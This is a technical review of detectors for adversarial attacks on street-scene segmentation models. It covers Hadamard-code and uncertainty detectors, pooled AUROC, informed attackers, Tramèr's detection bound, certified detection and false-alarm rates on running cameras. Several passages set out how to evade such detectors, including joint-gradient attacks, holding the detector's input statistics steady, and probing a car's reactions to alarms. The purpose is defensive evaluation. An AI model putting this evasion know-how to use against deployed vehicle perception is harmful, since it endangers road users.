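With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the best accuracy is 69.1% for the weak attack and 97.7% for the strong one, an average of 83.4%. Those two accuracies use different thresholds, and no single threshold averages above 79.7% across both attacks. The best threshold for the weak attack also flags nearly a third of clean images. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector would miss three quarters of the weak attacks.

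On a balanced test set, a threshold that flags every image, or none, is right half the time, so an attack that the detector misses completely still counts as 50% in the average. An accuracy of 89.36% on such a set means that the share of attacked images missed and the share of clean images flagged add up to about 21%, but it doesn't show how the errors divide between the two.

The average accuracy also depends on the choice of attacks. The 2024 study describes 22 attack settings, counting each strength separately, and 12 of them are versions of FGSM, the method used to make the training images. If all settings are weighted equally, these versions account for more than half of the average. Maag and colleagues also calculated the true-positive rate at 5% false positives, which is closer to what an operator needs, but their main result is the accuracy.

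### A code that exposes contradictions

Uncertainty fails as a signal when the attack leaves the model confident. The codewords of Görnhardt and colleagues let a detector check instead whether the output contradicts itself. An ordinary segmentation model ends with a step called softmax, which turns whatever the network has computed into probabilities that add up to 1, so its output always looks consistent. The bits that their model, HadamardNet, predicts can disagree with one another. With four classes and four bits, the codewords are:

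| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any two codewords differ in exactly two bits. The length of a Hadamard code must be a power of two and at least the number of classes, so the 19 Cityscapes classes need at least 32 bits.

The network outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each bit. Bit 2 is 1 for road and pedestrian, so its value is the probability that the pixel shows either one. Bit 3 gives the probability of road or car, and bit 4 the probability of road or sky. An output of (1, 0.96, 0.93, 0.91) is consistent because it corresponds exactly to probabilities of 0.90 for road, 0.03 for car, 0.06 for pedestrian and 0.01 for sky.

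The output (1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) does not match any consistent set of class probabilities. If "road or pedestrian" and "road or car" both have a probability of 0.9, road alone must have at least 0.8. But "road or sky" has only 0.1, so road can have at most 0.1.

To decode an output $h$ of $L$ bits, the method first rescales the bits to run from −1 to 1 and compares them with each codeword:

$$\tilde P = \frac{1}{L}\,\check H^{\mathsf T}(2h - 1),$$

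where each column of $\check H$ is a codeword with its zeros replaced by −1. For the contradictory output, this gives 0.45 for road, car and pedestrian, and −0.35 for sky. The four values add up to 1, but a probability can't be negative. The decoder therefore looks for the nearest valid set of probabilities:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\; \lVert P - \tilde P \rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_s \ge 0,\;\; \sum_s P_s = 1 .$$

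The solution subtracts the same amount from every value and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the final values add up to 1. Here it subtracts 0.117, which leaves one third each for road, car and pedestrian and zero for sky. The difference $e = P^{*} - \tilde P$ measures the contradiction. The absolute values of its entries add up to 0.70 for this pixel and 0 for the consistent one.

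The simplest alarm score is the average of this sum over all pixels. However, clean images also contain contradictions where the model is unsure, so a crowded street could trigger the alarm without an attack. Görnhardt and colleagues found that FGSM at ε = 8 out of 255 increased the contradictions even among pixels with the same confidence. This makes sense, since an attack designed only to change the decoded class doesn't need to keep the bits consistent.

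Their best segmentation detector uses this difference. A small network trained on clean images takes a pixel's confidence and entropy and predicts the level that the leftover stays below for 85% of such pixels. The alarm score is the share of pixels whose leftover is above the predicted level. Training deliberately includes many of the pixels with the largest leftovers, so the share on an ordinary clean image may be well under 15%.

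Training SegFormer to predict the code took 160,000 steps. On Cityscapes, the new version had an mIoU of 76.5%, compared with 76.4% for the ordinary version. On BDD100K, a more varied set of driving images, mIoU fell from 59.5% to 57.6%.

### The comparison on Cityscapes

Görnhardt and colleagues tested the detectors on SegFormer with five kinds of perturbation, each at strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, measured as the root-mean-square change. They then pooled the strengths. AUROC for three of the detectors was:

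| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Metzen attack | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 95.7% | 92.2% | 45.0% | 62.9% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
| Hadamard code | 95.9% | 96.1% | 75.9% | 68.5% | 64.4% | 80.2% |
| Three passes | 97.1% | 98.2% | 78.0% | 64.2% | 65.4% | 80.7% |

The detector by Maag and colleagues, trained on FGSM, reached 74.8% overall. It did very well on FGSM but fell behind on the other perturbations. The overall scores of the three-pass detector and the Hadamard detector are too close to separate statistically. The three-pass detector, which also runs the model on simplified versions of the image, takes 366 billion operations per image, compared with 124 billion for the Hadamard detector.

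The Hadamard detector's overall score is 8.6 points higher than entropy's. The Metzen attack accounts for 6.2 of those points, and the two score almost the same on FGSM.

The attack in that column hides cars with the method that Metzen and colleagues used to hide pedestrians. The method can compute one universal pattern or separate noise for each image. Görnhardt and colleagues describe an iterative attack similar to PGD, which suggests they used separate noise. The attack makes the model output a coherent map of a street without cars, and the model can assign that map high confidence.

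The AUROC is probably only 45.0% because the alarm responds to high entropy, and this attack lowers entropy outside the cars. The attack's target for each pixel there is the label the model already predicts, so the attack raises that label's probability, even along edges where the prediction was uncertain. Making the alarm respond to low entropy instead would help detect this attack but ruin detection of FGSM.

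This result seems to contradict the 96.89% that Maag and Fischer reported for deleted pedestrians, also using uncertainty features. Attack strength probably explains much of the difference, since their noise was stronger than any in the pooled test. SegFormer may explain some of it, because uncertainty-based detection was also weaker on that model in the 2024 study.

Pooled AUROC doesn't test whether one threshold works for all perturbations, although Görnhardt and colleagues present it that way. AUROC compares attacked images with clean ones in pairs, so if every group of attacked images is the same size and is compared with the same clean images, the pooled AUROC is the average of the separate ones. In the table, the Hadamard detector's five separate scores average 80.2%, in line with its pooled score. Pooling does stop a study from reporting only the perturbation strengths that suit its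 detector.

The overall score also depends on which perturbations the detector is expected to flag. Two of the five are random noise, which does little harm at low strengths. Over the three attacks alone, the averages are 77.6% for entropy, 89.3% for the Hadamard code and 91.1% for the three-pass method. The extra passes therefore give a small improvement over the Hadamard code for an operator who wants to detect only attacks.

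The Hadamard result isn't entirely a test on unseen attacks either. The training used no attacked images, but Görnhardt and colleagues compared several ways of training the segmentation model and chose the one with the best detection results on the same Cityscapes validation images and most of the same perturbations. AUROC against the Metzen attack ranged from 63.8% to 84.5% across the options.

The advantage may also depend on the dataset. On ADE20K, which has varied scenes and 150 classes, all the detectors performed much closer to random guessing, and simple confidence measures scored slightly higher overall than the Hadamard code.

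### Weak attacks are the hard ones

Görnhardt and colleagues break the results down by attack strength in their supplement. The Cityscapes rows below use their best detector, and the BDD100K rows use the simpler score that averages the leftovers. The last column gives the share of attacked images caught at a 5% false-positive rate, pooled over all strengths.

| Images | Attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Caught |
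|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | FGSM | 90.9% | 93.6% | 93.7% | 94.1% | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| Cityscapes | PGD | 90.6% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 94.1% | 91.9% | 82.5% |
| Cityscapes | Metzen attack | 61.3% | 69.6% | 80.1% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 31.9% |
| BDD100K | FGSM | 65.1% | 77.7% | 86.6% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 40.3% |
| BDD100K | PGD | 57.7% | 68.1% | 85.9% | 95.7% | 96.9% | 47.0% |
| BDD100K | Metzen attack | 55.5% | 59.3% | 67.7% | 80.2% | 90.6% | 21.2% |

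(The first five columns of figures are AUROC. On Cityscapes, their averages differ from the pooled scores by up to about two points, perhaps because they come from different training runs.)

In every row, detection is worst at ε = 1. The effect is clearest for the Metzen attack on Cityscapes, where AUROC rises from 61.3% at ε = 1 to 91.9% at ε = 16. A study that tested this attack at only one ε could therefore report a good detector or one not much better than guessing, depending on the value it chose. The last column uses a single threshold, at which the detector misses about two thirds of the images with deleted cars.

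Stronger attacks are usually easier to catch. The only clear exception is PGD on Cityscapes, for both entropy and the Hadamard code. Maag and Fischer saw something similar with untargeted iterative FGSM, where the segmentation map collapsed into a few large regions that the model was confident about.

Perturbation strength also helps explain why published results differ so widely. The PGD attacks detected almost perfectly on ship images had a strength of about 26 out of 255, if the study used the usual scale, and Maag and Fischer's attacks that deleted pedestrians used 25.5. DAAIN did little better than chance on iterated attacks at about 2.5. The studies differ in many other ways, but we would expect a large gap from the difference in strength alone.

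Even weak attacks can do damage. At ε = 2 out of 255, Metzen and colleagues made most pixels take their labels from a false map. An attacker has no reason to use more noise than needed, so the most useful figure would be the detection rate at the lowest strength that still makes the cars disappear from the segmentation. Görnhardt and colleagues measured the damage at each strength by mIoU, which barely changes when one class is lost, so their results don't show what that lowest strength is.

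## Does it hold against an attacker who knows about it?

In most of the experiments so far, the attack targeted only the segmentation model. An informed attacker knows about the detector and looks for a perturbation that fools the model without being detected. This attacker can still use FGSM, PGD or any other fixed attack, so at a given perturbation strength, the detector's lowest detection rate on fixed attacks is an upper bound on its detection rate against an informed attacker.

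The true rate can be far below that bound, because the detector is usually a neural network too and can be attacked with the same gradient methods. Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested OSAD, a method that detects unfamiliar images for a whole-image classifier. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 82.7% without an attack, 81.3% when PGD at ε = 8/255 targeted the classifier, and 54.4% when PGD targeted the detection score instead.

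Von Baußnern and colleagues wrote that they chose their attacks to test DAAIN against the strongest possible adversaries, by which they meant attackers with full access to the segmentation model. But none of the attacks tried to lower DAAIN's own score.

### Attacking both networks at once

Metzen and colleagues built an informed attack on their own detector, which reads the activations of a whole-image classifier. Let $J_{\mathrm{cls}}$ be the classifier's loss for the correct label and $J_{\mathrm{det}}$ the detector's loss for the label "attacked". Raising the first makes the classifier wrong, and raising the second makes the detector more confident that the image is clean. The attack raises both:

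$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big\{x^{t} + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\mathrm{cls}}) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\mathrm{det}})\big]\Big\}.$$

The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two gradients, and the step size α was 0.25 on the 0–255 scale. At σ = 0.3, a pixel value moves by 0.25 per step where the two gradients agree in sign. Where they disagree, it moves by only 0.1, in the direction that increases the classifier's error.

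With ε = 1 out of 255, this attack defeated a detector trained on ordinary attacks. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector's accuracy was close to chance, and the classifier's fell below 30%. The test included only attacked images that the classifier got wrong, because an attacker could otherwise fool the detector by leaving the image unchanged.

Metzen and colleagues then trained the detector against this attacker, computing each new attack from the detector's current weights and with a random σ, so the attacker and detector adapted to each other throughout training. They had thought this might prevent training from converging, but it converged without careful tuning. The resulting detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ they tried.

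That is a real improvement, but 70% accuracy is poor for a detector. If clean and attacked images count equally, the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to 60%, so a detector with false alarms on 10% of clean images would miss half the attacks. The detector was also tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on.

Metzen and colleagues give two possible reasons for the improvement. Training may have left fewer perturbations that fool both networks, or it may have made them harder to find by following the gradient. In the second case the perturbations still exist, and an attacker with a better search method could find them.

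The same attack would work on a segmentation model if $J_{\mathrm{cls}}$ were replaced by a segmentation loss, such as the one Metzen, Kumar and colleagues used to remove pedestrians from the predicted segmentation. The tests of DAAIN and of the uncertainty-based detectors by Maag and colleagues did not include this kind of attack.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detection is closer in difficulty to classification than it looks, even though a detector only has to notice an attack and doesn't have to recover the right label.

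Take a whole-image classifier with a detector attached. Call the pair robust on a clean image $x$ at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- The detector doesn't flag $x$, and the classifier labels $x$ correctly.
- For every input within ε of $x$, either the detector flags it or the classifier labels it correctly.

One can turn such a pair into a classifier that has no alarm and correctly labels every input within ε/2 of $x$. Given an input $\hat x$, the new classifier returns the ordinary label if the detector doesn't flag $\hat x$. Otherwise, it searches all points within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for a point $x'$ that the detector doesn't flag, and returns the label of $x'$.

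The proof is short. Suppose $\hat x$ lies within ε/2 of $x$. The search can't come back empty, because $x$ itself is within reach and unflagged. It may find some other point $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x, x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon .$$

So $x'$ is an unflagged point within ε of $x$, and the second condition guarantees its label is correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

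The result holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Work on segmentation defines ε as either the largest change to any pixel value or the root-mean-square change, and both obey it. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε.

Nobody could run the search in practice. Its use is as a check on published results. Tramèr bounds the error of the pair by adding up everything that can go wrong:

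$$\text{error} \le \text{false-positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{ordinary classification error}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, the three terms were at most 20%, 19% and 5%. These add up to 44%, so the detector and classifier together were right at least 56% of the time against attacks with a total change (the square root of the summed squared changes) of 4.0. That implies a slow classifier with 56% accuracy at 2.0, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Twelve of the 14 published detectors he checked implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

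The comparison isn't a refutation, because the implied classifier can search without a time limit and real ones can't. Tramèr argues that extra computation at test time is unlikely to explain the gap, since robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of training data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can produce a classifier that labels every training image correctly under attack but does much worse on new images. His argument is a judgement about current methods, which the theorem neither proves nor disproves.

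The theorem also allows for useful detectors. A detector for attacks at 8/255 could be as good as the best classifier at 4/255, which classified about 79% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in 2021. Methods with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

### What counts as a correct map?

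Unlike a whole-image label, which is either right or wrong, a segmentation map is nearly always partly wrong. If "correct" meant that every pixel was right, no model would meet the theorem's first condition, even on unperturbed street images, so the theorem would not apply to any model.

The proof needs only a set $A(x)$ of acceptable maps, fixed in advance for each clean image $x$, rather than a single correct map. If the detector passes $x$, and the model's maps of $x$ and of every other unflagged input within ε of $x$ are all in $A(x)$, then the search returns an acceptable map for every input within ε/2 of $x$.

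The answer depends on which segmentations the developer considers acceptable. Mean IoU is a poor criterion because it is normally computed over a whole test set. A limit on the share of pixels whose labels change works for a single image but can be too loose. At 512 by 1024 pixels, a 1% limit allows 5,243 labels to change, enough to erase a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 130 tall. A better rule for a car might require 90% of all pixels to match the annotators' labels, along with at least half the pixels of every pedestrian.

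False positives count against the first condition. A detector that flags every image meets the second condition, but leaves no unflagged point for the search to find. The bound for segmentation therefore has the same three terms, except that the share of clean images with unacceptable maps replaces the classification error. If these terms are 5% for false alarms, 10% for missed attacks and 20% for unacceptable clean maps, the implied slow segmentation model is right on at least 65% of images at half the perturbation strength.

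A developer could eliminate the last term by comparing each map with the model's own map of the clean image, but the implied model may then miss the same pedestrians as the original.

With a suitable rule, Tramèr's check also works for segmentation, by comparing the detector at ε with robust segmentation models at ε/2. Halmosi and colleagues found that most of those models are less robust than first reported, so a nearly perfect detection rate against *all* perturbations at 8/255 would imply a large advance in robust segmentation. It is more likely that the test attacks were too weak.

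The theorem does not cover patch attacks, because its proof relies on the triangle inequality, which fails for them. If an attacker may alter one rectangle of a given size, two such changes in a row can alter two separate rectangles, which no single patch could do.

### Direct attacks on off-distribution detectors

The gap that Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured for OSAD was part of a wider test. They took detectors meant to separate familiar images (CIFAR-10) from unfamiliar ones (eight other datasets, including digits, birds and flowers) and ran PGD at ε = 8/255 directly on the detection score. The attack can make familiar images look unfamiliar, the reverse, or both. AUROC for some of the detectors was:

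| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| ALOE, highest class probability | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT, OpenMax score | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

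Under attack, the detector that scored best on unaltered images ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. ALOE and HAT, which use adversarial training, did better, but every method except ATD did worse than guessing when both groups were attacked. This is the hardest case because the attack can push the two groups' scores past each other. When PGD altered only one group, some adversarially trained methods stayed above 50%.

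ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator, is the researchers' own proposal. It has three parts:

- A frozen network, trained beforehand to classify CIFAR-10 images under attack, turns each image into features.
- A generator produces artificial features that are meant to pass for those of familiar images.
- The discriminator learns to separate the features of familiar images from the artificial ones and from those of real unfamiliar images (photographs of food).

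During training, PGD alters the real images of both kinds to push the discriminator towards the wrong answer. The generator's images need no further attack because it is already trained to fool the discriminator.

Robustness depends heavily on the frozen network. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with one trained in the ordinary way, AUROC with both groups attacked dropped from 69.3% to 2.9%. A discriminator that worked on the images directly, with no frozen network, reached 56.0%. Training a detector against attacks may therefore not be enough if it reads the activations of an ordinary segmentation model, because a small perturbation may be able to move those activations almost anywhere.

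ATD also does not detect tampering. It is trained to treat an attacked CIFAR-10 image the same as a clean one, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a familiar subject. If it were trained on street scenes, it would learn to accept an attacked frame of an ordinary street, which is another reason to keep the two alarms separate.

### Keeping the detector secret

The attacker may not have access to the detector. Maag and Fischer assume that it is "kept secret or not attacked", and Maag and colleagues assume that it stays private even if the attacker has full access to the segmentation model. Von Baußnern and colleagues add a secret key, the random set of points at which DAAIN samples the activations. They argue that an attacker without the detector and the key can't compute a gradient through the detector. Metzen and colleagues note that a detector's output can stay inside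 the system, whereas a classifier's output often has to reach the user.

Keeping the detector secret makes attacks harder. Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed perturbations on seven other detectors and applied them to ATD. With both groups of images attacked, ATD's AUROC was between 86.5% and 92.8%, compared with 69.3% under PGD computed on ATD itself. But the transferred perturbations came from single-step FGSM on detectors built quite differently from ATD, so an attacker who trained a close copy of ATD would probably do better.

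An attacker can easily build a copy of DAAIN or of Maag and Fischer's detector, because the code for both is public, and so is the Cityscapes dataset. Only the fitted weights, the threshold and DAAIN's key remain secret.

For most of the uncertainty-based detectors, the attacker may not even need a copy. Apart from the version that reads the whole entropy map, they compute their score from 22 averages of the segmentation model's output. Anyone with that model can calculate these averages, written φ(x) below, and their gradients. The attacker can then look for a perturbation that does the damage while keeping the averages almost unchanged, by maximizing

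$$-L\big(f(x'),\, y^{\mathrm{target}}\big) - \lambda\,\lVert \varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $y^{\mathrm{target}}$ is the false map and λ sets the weight of the second term. If φ(x′) equals φ(x), every detector that reads only these averages gives the two images the same score, whatever its secret weights. Deleting a pedestrian has to change the average probability of the pedestrian class a little, but so does a pedestrian walking out of the frame. Neither paper tested such an attack.

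DAAIN's key gives more protection, since an attacker who doesn't know which 1,784 activations the detector uses would have to keep many more of them steady. But the key is the same for all images, so one leak exposes every camera that uses it. Because DAAIN trains on a single graphics card, an operator could give each vehicle its own key and detector. Even so, secrecy can't add much, because the detector barely beat guessing against iterated FGSM attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

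An attacker who owns the same type of car can also take the computer apart, or show the camera altered images and watch how the car reacts. If the car slows down or hands over control at every alarm, the attacker can learn from each trial whether the detector's score was above the threshold, without seeing the score itself.

### Certified detection

A certified detector is proven to flag every successful attack up to a stated strength, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive such a guarantee for whole-image classifiers in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. Strength here again means the total change, with pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale.

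The guarantee rests on the classifier's Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how far its outputs can move for a given change to the input. Define the margin $q(x)$ as the gap between the highest class score and the runner-up. Suppose an attack changes the label from road to car. On the clean image, road leads car by at least $q(x)$, and on the attacked image $\hat x$, car leads road by at least $q(\hat x)$. The difference between the two scores has therefore moved by at least the sum of the margins, and the Lipschitz constant limits this movement:

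$$q(x) + q(\hat x) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon .$$

The clean margin is unknown but can't be negative, so the attacked image has a margin of at most $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon$. Flagging every image with a margin that small catches every successful attack within ε. The false alarms are the clean images that lie this close to a class boundary.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on SortNet, a network built so that its Lipschitz constant is known to be 1. It flagged all successful attacks on CIFAR-10, at these false-positive rates:

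| ε (total change) | Average change per pixel value, out of 255 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 95.0% |

(The middle column is the root-mean-square change if the attacker spreads the perturbation over the whole image. The discussion in the paper gives 35–41% for the certified detector at ε = 0.5, but those figures belong to its approximate detectors.)

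Zhang and colleagues report higher rates, such as 22.0% at ε = 0.1, for an existing rule that flags images whose certified radius is below ε. As written, the two rules are the same inequality with its terms rearranged. The improvement must therefore come from a difference in how the rules were applied, perhaps in the constant, rather than from the idea of detection itself.

Some of the false positives come from protecting clean images that lie almost on a boundary. If the operator needs protection only for images that would have passed the test before the attack, half the threshold, $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon/2$, is enough. The clean and attacked margins add up to at most $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon$, so if the clean margin is above half of that, the attacked margin must be below half. If the table reflects this test, the false-positive rate at ε = 1.0 would fall from 95.0% to 58.5%. This is the same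 factor of two as in Tramèr's theorem. However, an attacker could alter a clean image that would have set off the alarm so that it no longer does.

No useful value of $L$ is known for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each image by perturbing the image again and measuring how quickly the margin changes. On VGG16, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors flagged all the attacked images at ε = 0.1, but they also flagged about 30% of clean images. The proof covered about 75% of the attacks. At ε = 0.5, the detectors flagged about 93% of clean images.

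The proof covers an attacked image only if the estimate is high enough. Researchers can check this in an experiment because they have the clean original, but an operator can't tell which frames the proof covers. The share of attacked images covered also depends on the attack. For one detector on ImageNet at ε = 0.1, it fell from 63.8% to 11.6% when the attacker tried to make the wrong label as confident as possible. A more thorough estimate raised it to 92.6%, but required more computation and caused slightly more false alarms. At most 2.8% of these attack attempts got through, but the attacker didn't try to distort the estimate itself, which an informed attacker could do.

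Robust training also helps. Adversarially training VGG16 cut one detector's false-positive rate at ε = 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, because it moved clean images further from the class boundaries.

The certified attack strengths are small for a street scene. On a 512 by 1024 pixel image, an FGSM attack that changes each pixel value by 2/255 makes a total change of about 9.8, nearly ten times the largest ε in the table. When Zhang and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value instead of the total change, as most segmentation attacks do, the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was already 90.5% at ε = 2/255.

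They leave segmentation to future work. The inequality would apply to each pixel's class scores, but flagging every image that has a small margin somewhere would flag practically every street image, since the top scores are nearly always close along the edges of objects. Counting the small-margin pixels would be more useful. Every pixel whose label an attack changes must have a small margin in the attacked image, so the number of small-margin pixels limits the number of changed labels. If a detector flagged images with more than 2,000 small-margin pixels, no attack within the perturbation limit could erase a pedestrian of 5,000 pixels without being flagged. A developer would need a Lipschitz constant for the segmentation model low enough that most clean street images stay below that threshold.

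## What does a false-positive rate mean on a running camera?

A test set holds a few hundred or a few thousand clean images, but a camera recording 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the detector checks every frame and nearly all are clean, the number of false alarms an hour is about 108,000 times the false-positive rate.

In the ship study by Bouhlal and Brust, the image classifier for FGSM flagged 14 of 3,000 clean images, or 0.47%. Those images were satellite photographs, not video, so the figure is only an illustration here. On a camera running at 30 frames per second, the same rate would produce 504 false alarms an hour, or about one every seven seconds. A rate of 5%, at which several segmentation studies report their results, would produce 5,400 an hour. DAAIN's best single configuration, with an FPR95 of 58.0%, would produce 62,640. An operator who can tolerate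 one false alarm an hour needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 108,000, about 500 times lower than in the ship example.

### How many of the alarms are real?

That depends on the base rate π, the share of all incoming frames that are attacked. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

$$P(\text{attacked}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

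The fraction of alarms that are real is the number of attacked frames the detector flags divided by the number of all frames it flags, attacked or clean. The ship classifier caught 99.8% of the FGSM images. If one frame in a million is attacked, a million frames produce about one real alarm and 4,667 false ones, so about one alarm in 4,700 is real.

The table varies the base rate for this detector and for an imaginary one with the same true-positive rate but a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000:

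| Attacked frames | Alarms that are real, FPR 0.47% | Alarms that are real, FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% | almost 100% |

The last row is the usual test set, half clean and half attacked. A detector whose alarms are nearly always right on that set can have the same error rates on the road and still raise almost entirely false alarms, because attacked images are much rarer there.

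Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone put detectors on segmentation models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only 2% are real even when the detector catches every intrusion, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to ignore the alarm. The false-positive rate also matters more in the ship example, where raising detection from 99.8% to 100% would barely change the share of real alarms from one in 4,700,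 while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it.

The base rate of one in a million is an assumption, and Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective. Attacked frames are also unlikely to occur one at a time. If each attack lasts ten seconds, or 300 frames, that base rate means one attack in about 2,800 hours of recording, during which the detector would raise 1.4 million false alarms.

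AUROC doesn't show any of this, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. It also gives almost no weight to the thresholds a camera needs, since false-positive rates below 0.05% take up only one two-thousandth of the ROC curve's width. A detector that caught no attacks at those rates but every attack at higher ones would have an AUROC of 0.9995, which rounds to 1.000, yet its operator would have to accept 54 false alarms an hour to catch anything. The ship study's ten image classifiers all had an AUROC of 1.000, but they flagged between 0 and 19 of the 3,000 clean images. A camera that flagged clean frames at the highest of those rates would raise 684 false alarms an hour.

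### Detection at a stated false-positive rate

Results are more useful when they give the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports them this way for a network that computes a segmentation map and a depth map from the same street image.

Their detector relies on edges. The outline of a car should appear at the same place in the image, the segmentation map and the depth map, and an attack tends to pull these outlines apart. The detector extracts the edges from all three and measures how well each of the three pairs matches, using a standard index of structural similarity. It raises an alarm if at least two pairs fall below their thresholds. Klingner and colleagues set the thresholds on clean validation images to give a false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows the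 share of altered images that the detector then flagged:

| Images | Alteration | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | FGSM | 6% | 11% | 42% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| KITTI | PGD | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% | 91% |
| Cityscapes | FGSM | 9% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cityscapes | PGD | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Cityscapes | Gaussian noise | 11% | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

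(KITTI is another set of street images. Here ε is the root-mean-square change, presumably on the 0–255 scale.)

Flagging 5% of images at random would catch 5% of attacks, and the detector does little better than that at ε = 1. Klingner and colleagues point out that PGD at ε = 4 or less can badly damage the network's output on KITTI without being detected. Above that strength, the detector's results on Cityscapes are among the best for any detector of attacks on segmentation. But the system runs at 20 frames per second, so a 5% false-positive rate means one false alarm every second on average.

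On KITTI, raising the allowed false-positive rate to 20% increases detection of FGSM attacks at ε = 4 from 42% to about 90%. At ε = 16, Klingner and colleagues found a threshold that caught every attacked image and flagged none of the clean ones. But they had only 200 clean KITTI images, too few to establish a false-positive rate low enough for a running camera.

Part of the detection performance comes from training the network to line up its edges, which a developer can't do with a frozen model. Without this training, detection of FGSM attacks on Cityscapes falls from 43% to 27% at ε = 2 and from 100% to 82% at ε = 4.

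They also tested an informed attacker, who tried to keep the edges in the segmentation and depth maps consistent while damaging both. Detection hardly changed, and they concluded that even an attacker with full knowledge of the detector can't fool it. That conclusion is too strong, because all the informed attacks targeted both maps. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian from the segmentation map may not need to damage the depth map, and matching the edges should be easier without doing so.

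### Setting the threshold

Fixing the false-positive rate in advance requires only held-out clean images, as in the procedure for Cityscapes. For $n$ such images, the threshold is a quantile of their scores:

$$\tau = \mathrm{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\big\{s(x_1), \dots, s(x_n)\big\},$$

where α is the target false-positive rate. With α = 0.02, 2% of these images score above τ. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a study of whole-image classifiers, used this method with a target of 5%. Its argument against choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy was that real inputs are mostly harmless, so an accurate detector with many false positives would be useless for security.

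*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a model's activations from a small number of active features. It picks the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacked images compared with clean ones, averages the number active in each part of a new image, and flags the image if that average exceeds a threshold τ. The target false-positive rate is 2%, which would mean 2,160 false alarms an hour on a 30-frame-per-second camera.

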